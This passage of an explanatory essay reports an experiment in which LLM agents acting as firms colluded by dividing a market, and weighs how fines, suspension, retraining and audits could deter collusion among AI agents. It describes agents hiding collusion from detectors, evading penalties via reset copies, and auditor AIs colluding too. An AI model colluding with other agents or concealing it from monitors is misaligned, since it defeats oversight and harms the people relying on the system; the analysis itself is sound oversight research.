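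Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses the quantities that earn it the most given what the other makes, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Prices are about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 per round.

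The researchers compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned coordinating production, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, a program monitored the market for suspicious patterns and imposed escalating penalties, from a warning to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour, and every prompt included a notice of both firms' status.

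A penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of the penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about $356. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it is enough if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine is enough at 20%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times. They scored how far each market was from the independent outcome, on a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Complete market division in the example would score 4.

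| Regime | Average score | Strong or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties reduced the average score for all six combinations of models. The program imposed penalties as well as threatening them, issuing 427 fines and taking some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

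The comparison probably overstates what penalties achieve on their own. The notices in the third regime also told firms to diversify their production and reported their progress, while the written ban gave no feedback. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the fines contributed. The program also penalised firms for specialisation and market concentration, the same two things the score measures. The firms clearly stopped dividing the market so sharply, but they could have learned to keep prices high in a way the score misses. Their profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

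Using different models did not reduce collusion. Without rules, pairs of different models had an average score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. But Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and others that found less collusion among more varied agents, so the evidence is mixed. The market experiment isn't a fair test of Drexler's whole proposal, because it had only two firms, which met repeatedly, saw each other's actions and both gained from higher prices. It does suggest that buying models from different companies is not enough to prevent collusion.

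### Agents that can be copied, reset or retrained

The fines in the experiment reduced the profit that the prompt told each agent to pursue, so they would not deter the checker that secretly wants paperclips. Suspension affects a wider range of agents, because an agent can do little for any goal while it is switched off. But it might not deter an agent that expects another copy with the same goal to take its place.

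Fines also require the agent to have a lasting identity. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a penalised model by 1% and release it as a new one with a clean record. The firms in the market experiment could not avoid fines this way. Fining the owner, or holding a deposit, solves this problem because resetting the agent doesn't return the money. It also gives the owner a reason to choose and supervise agents carefully, whatever the agents' goals.

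Leniency is harder to transfer to AI agents. It works only if an agent fears a penalty and knows that it is colluding, but agents can divide a market without any explicit plan and so may not know. If copies of one model reason alike, they will probably all confess or all stay silent, so none has much reason to fear that another will confess first.

Retraining doesn't depend on the agent fearing anything, because it changes the agent directly. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs learned to collude much less when their training penalised prices above the market average. But training against a detector may also teach a system to hide its collusion. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad intentions favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some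 detectors out of training and using them only for audits.

Audits may carry over best from human inspectors to AI agents. If the response to a suspicious approval is to reject the work, the audit can work even when the agent doesn't care about the result. Because agents can be copied, an auditor can also repeat a review from a saved state with a different reward or without the partner, which is impossible with a human inspector. Resetting an agent doesn't erase the evidence as long as someone else keeps the logs. Exposure can help even without a penalty, as in the COLOSSEUM test where a monitor told the whole team about private deals.

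Limits on contact and memory also work without penalties, though they are less effective against copies that can predict each other. Rotating human inspectors breaks up corrupt relationships, but replacing one copy of a model with another only clears its memory of past favours. If the model itself tends to collude, the operator has to switch to a different model.

The detector in the market experiment was an ordinary program that applied fixed formulas, so it had no goals that could lead it to side with the firms. Formulas can be used there because quantities and market shares are easy to measure. No comparable formula can determine whether a reviewer missed a bug on purpose, so the auditor may need another capable AI system to judge the review, and that system might collude too.
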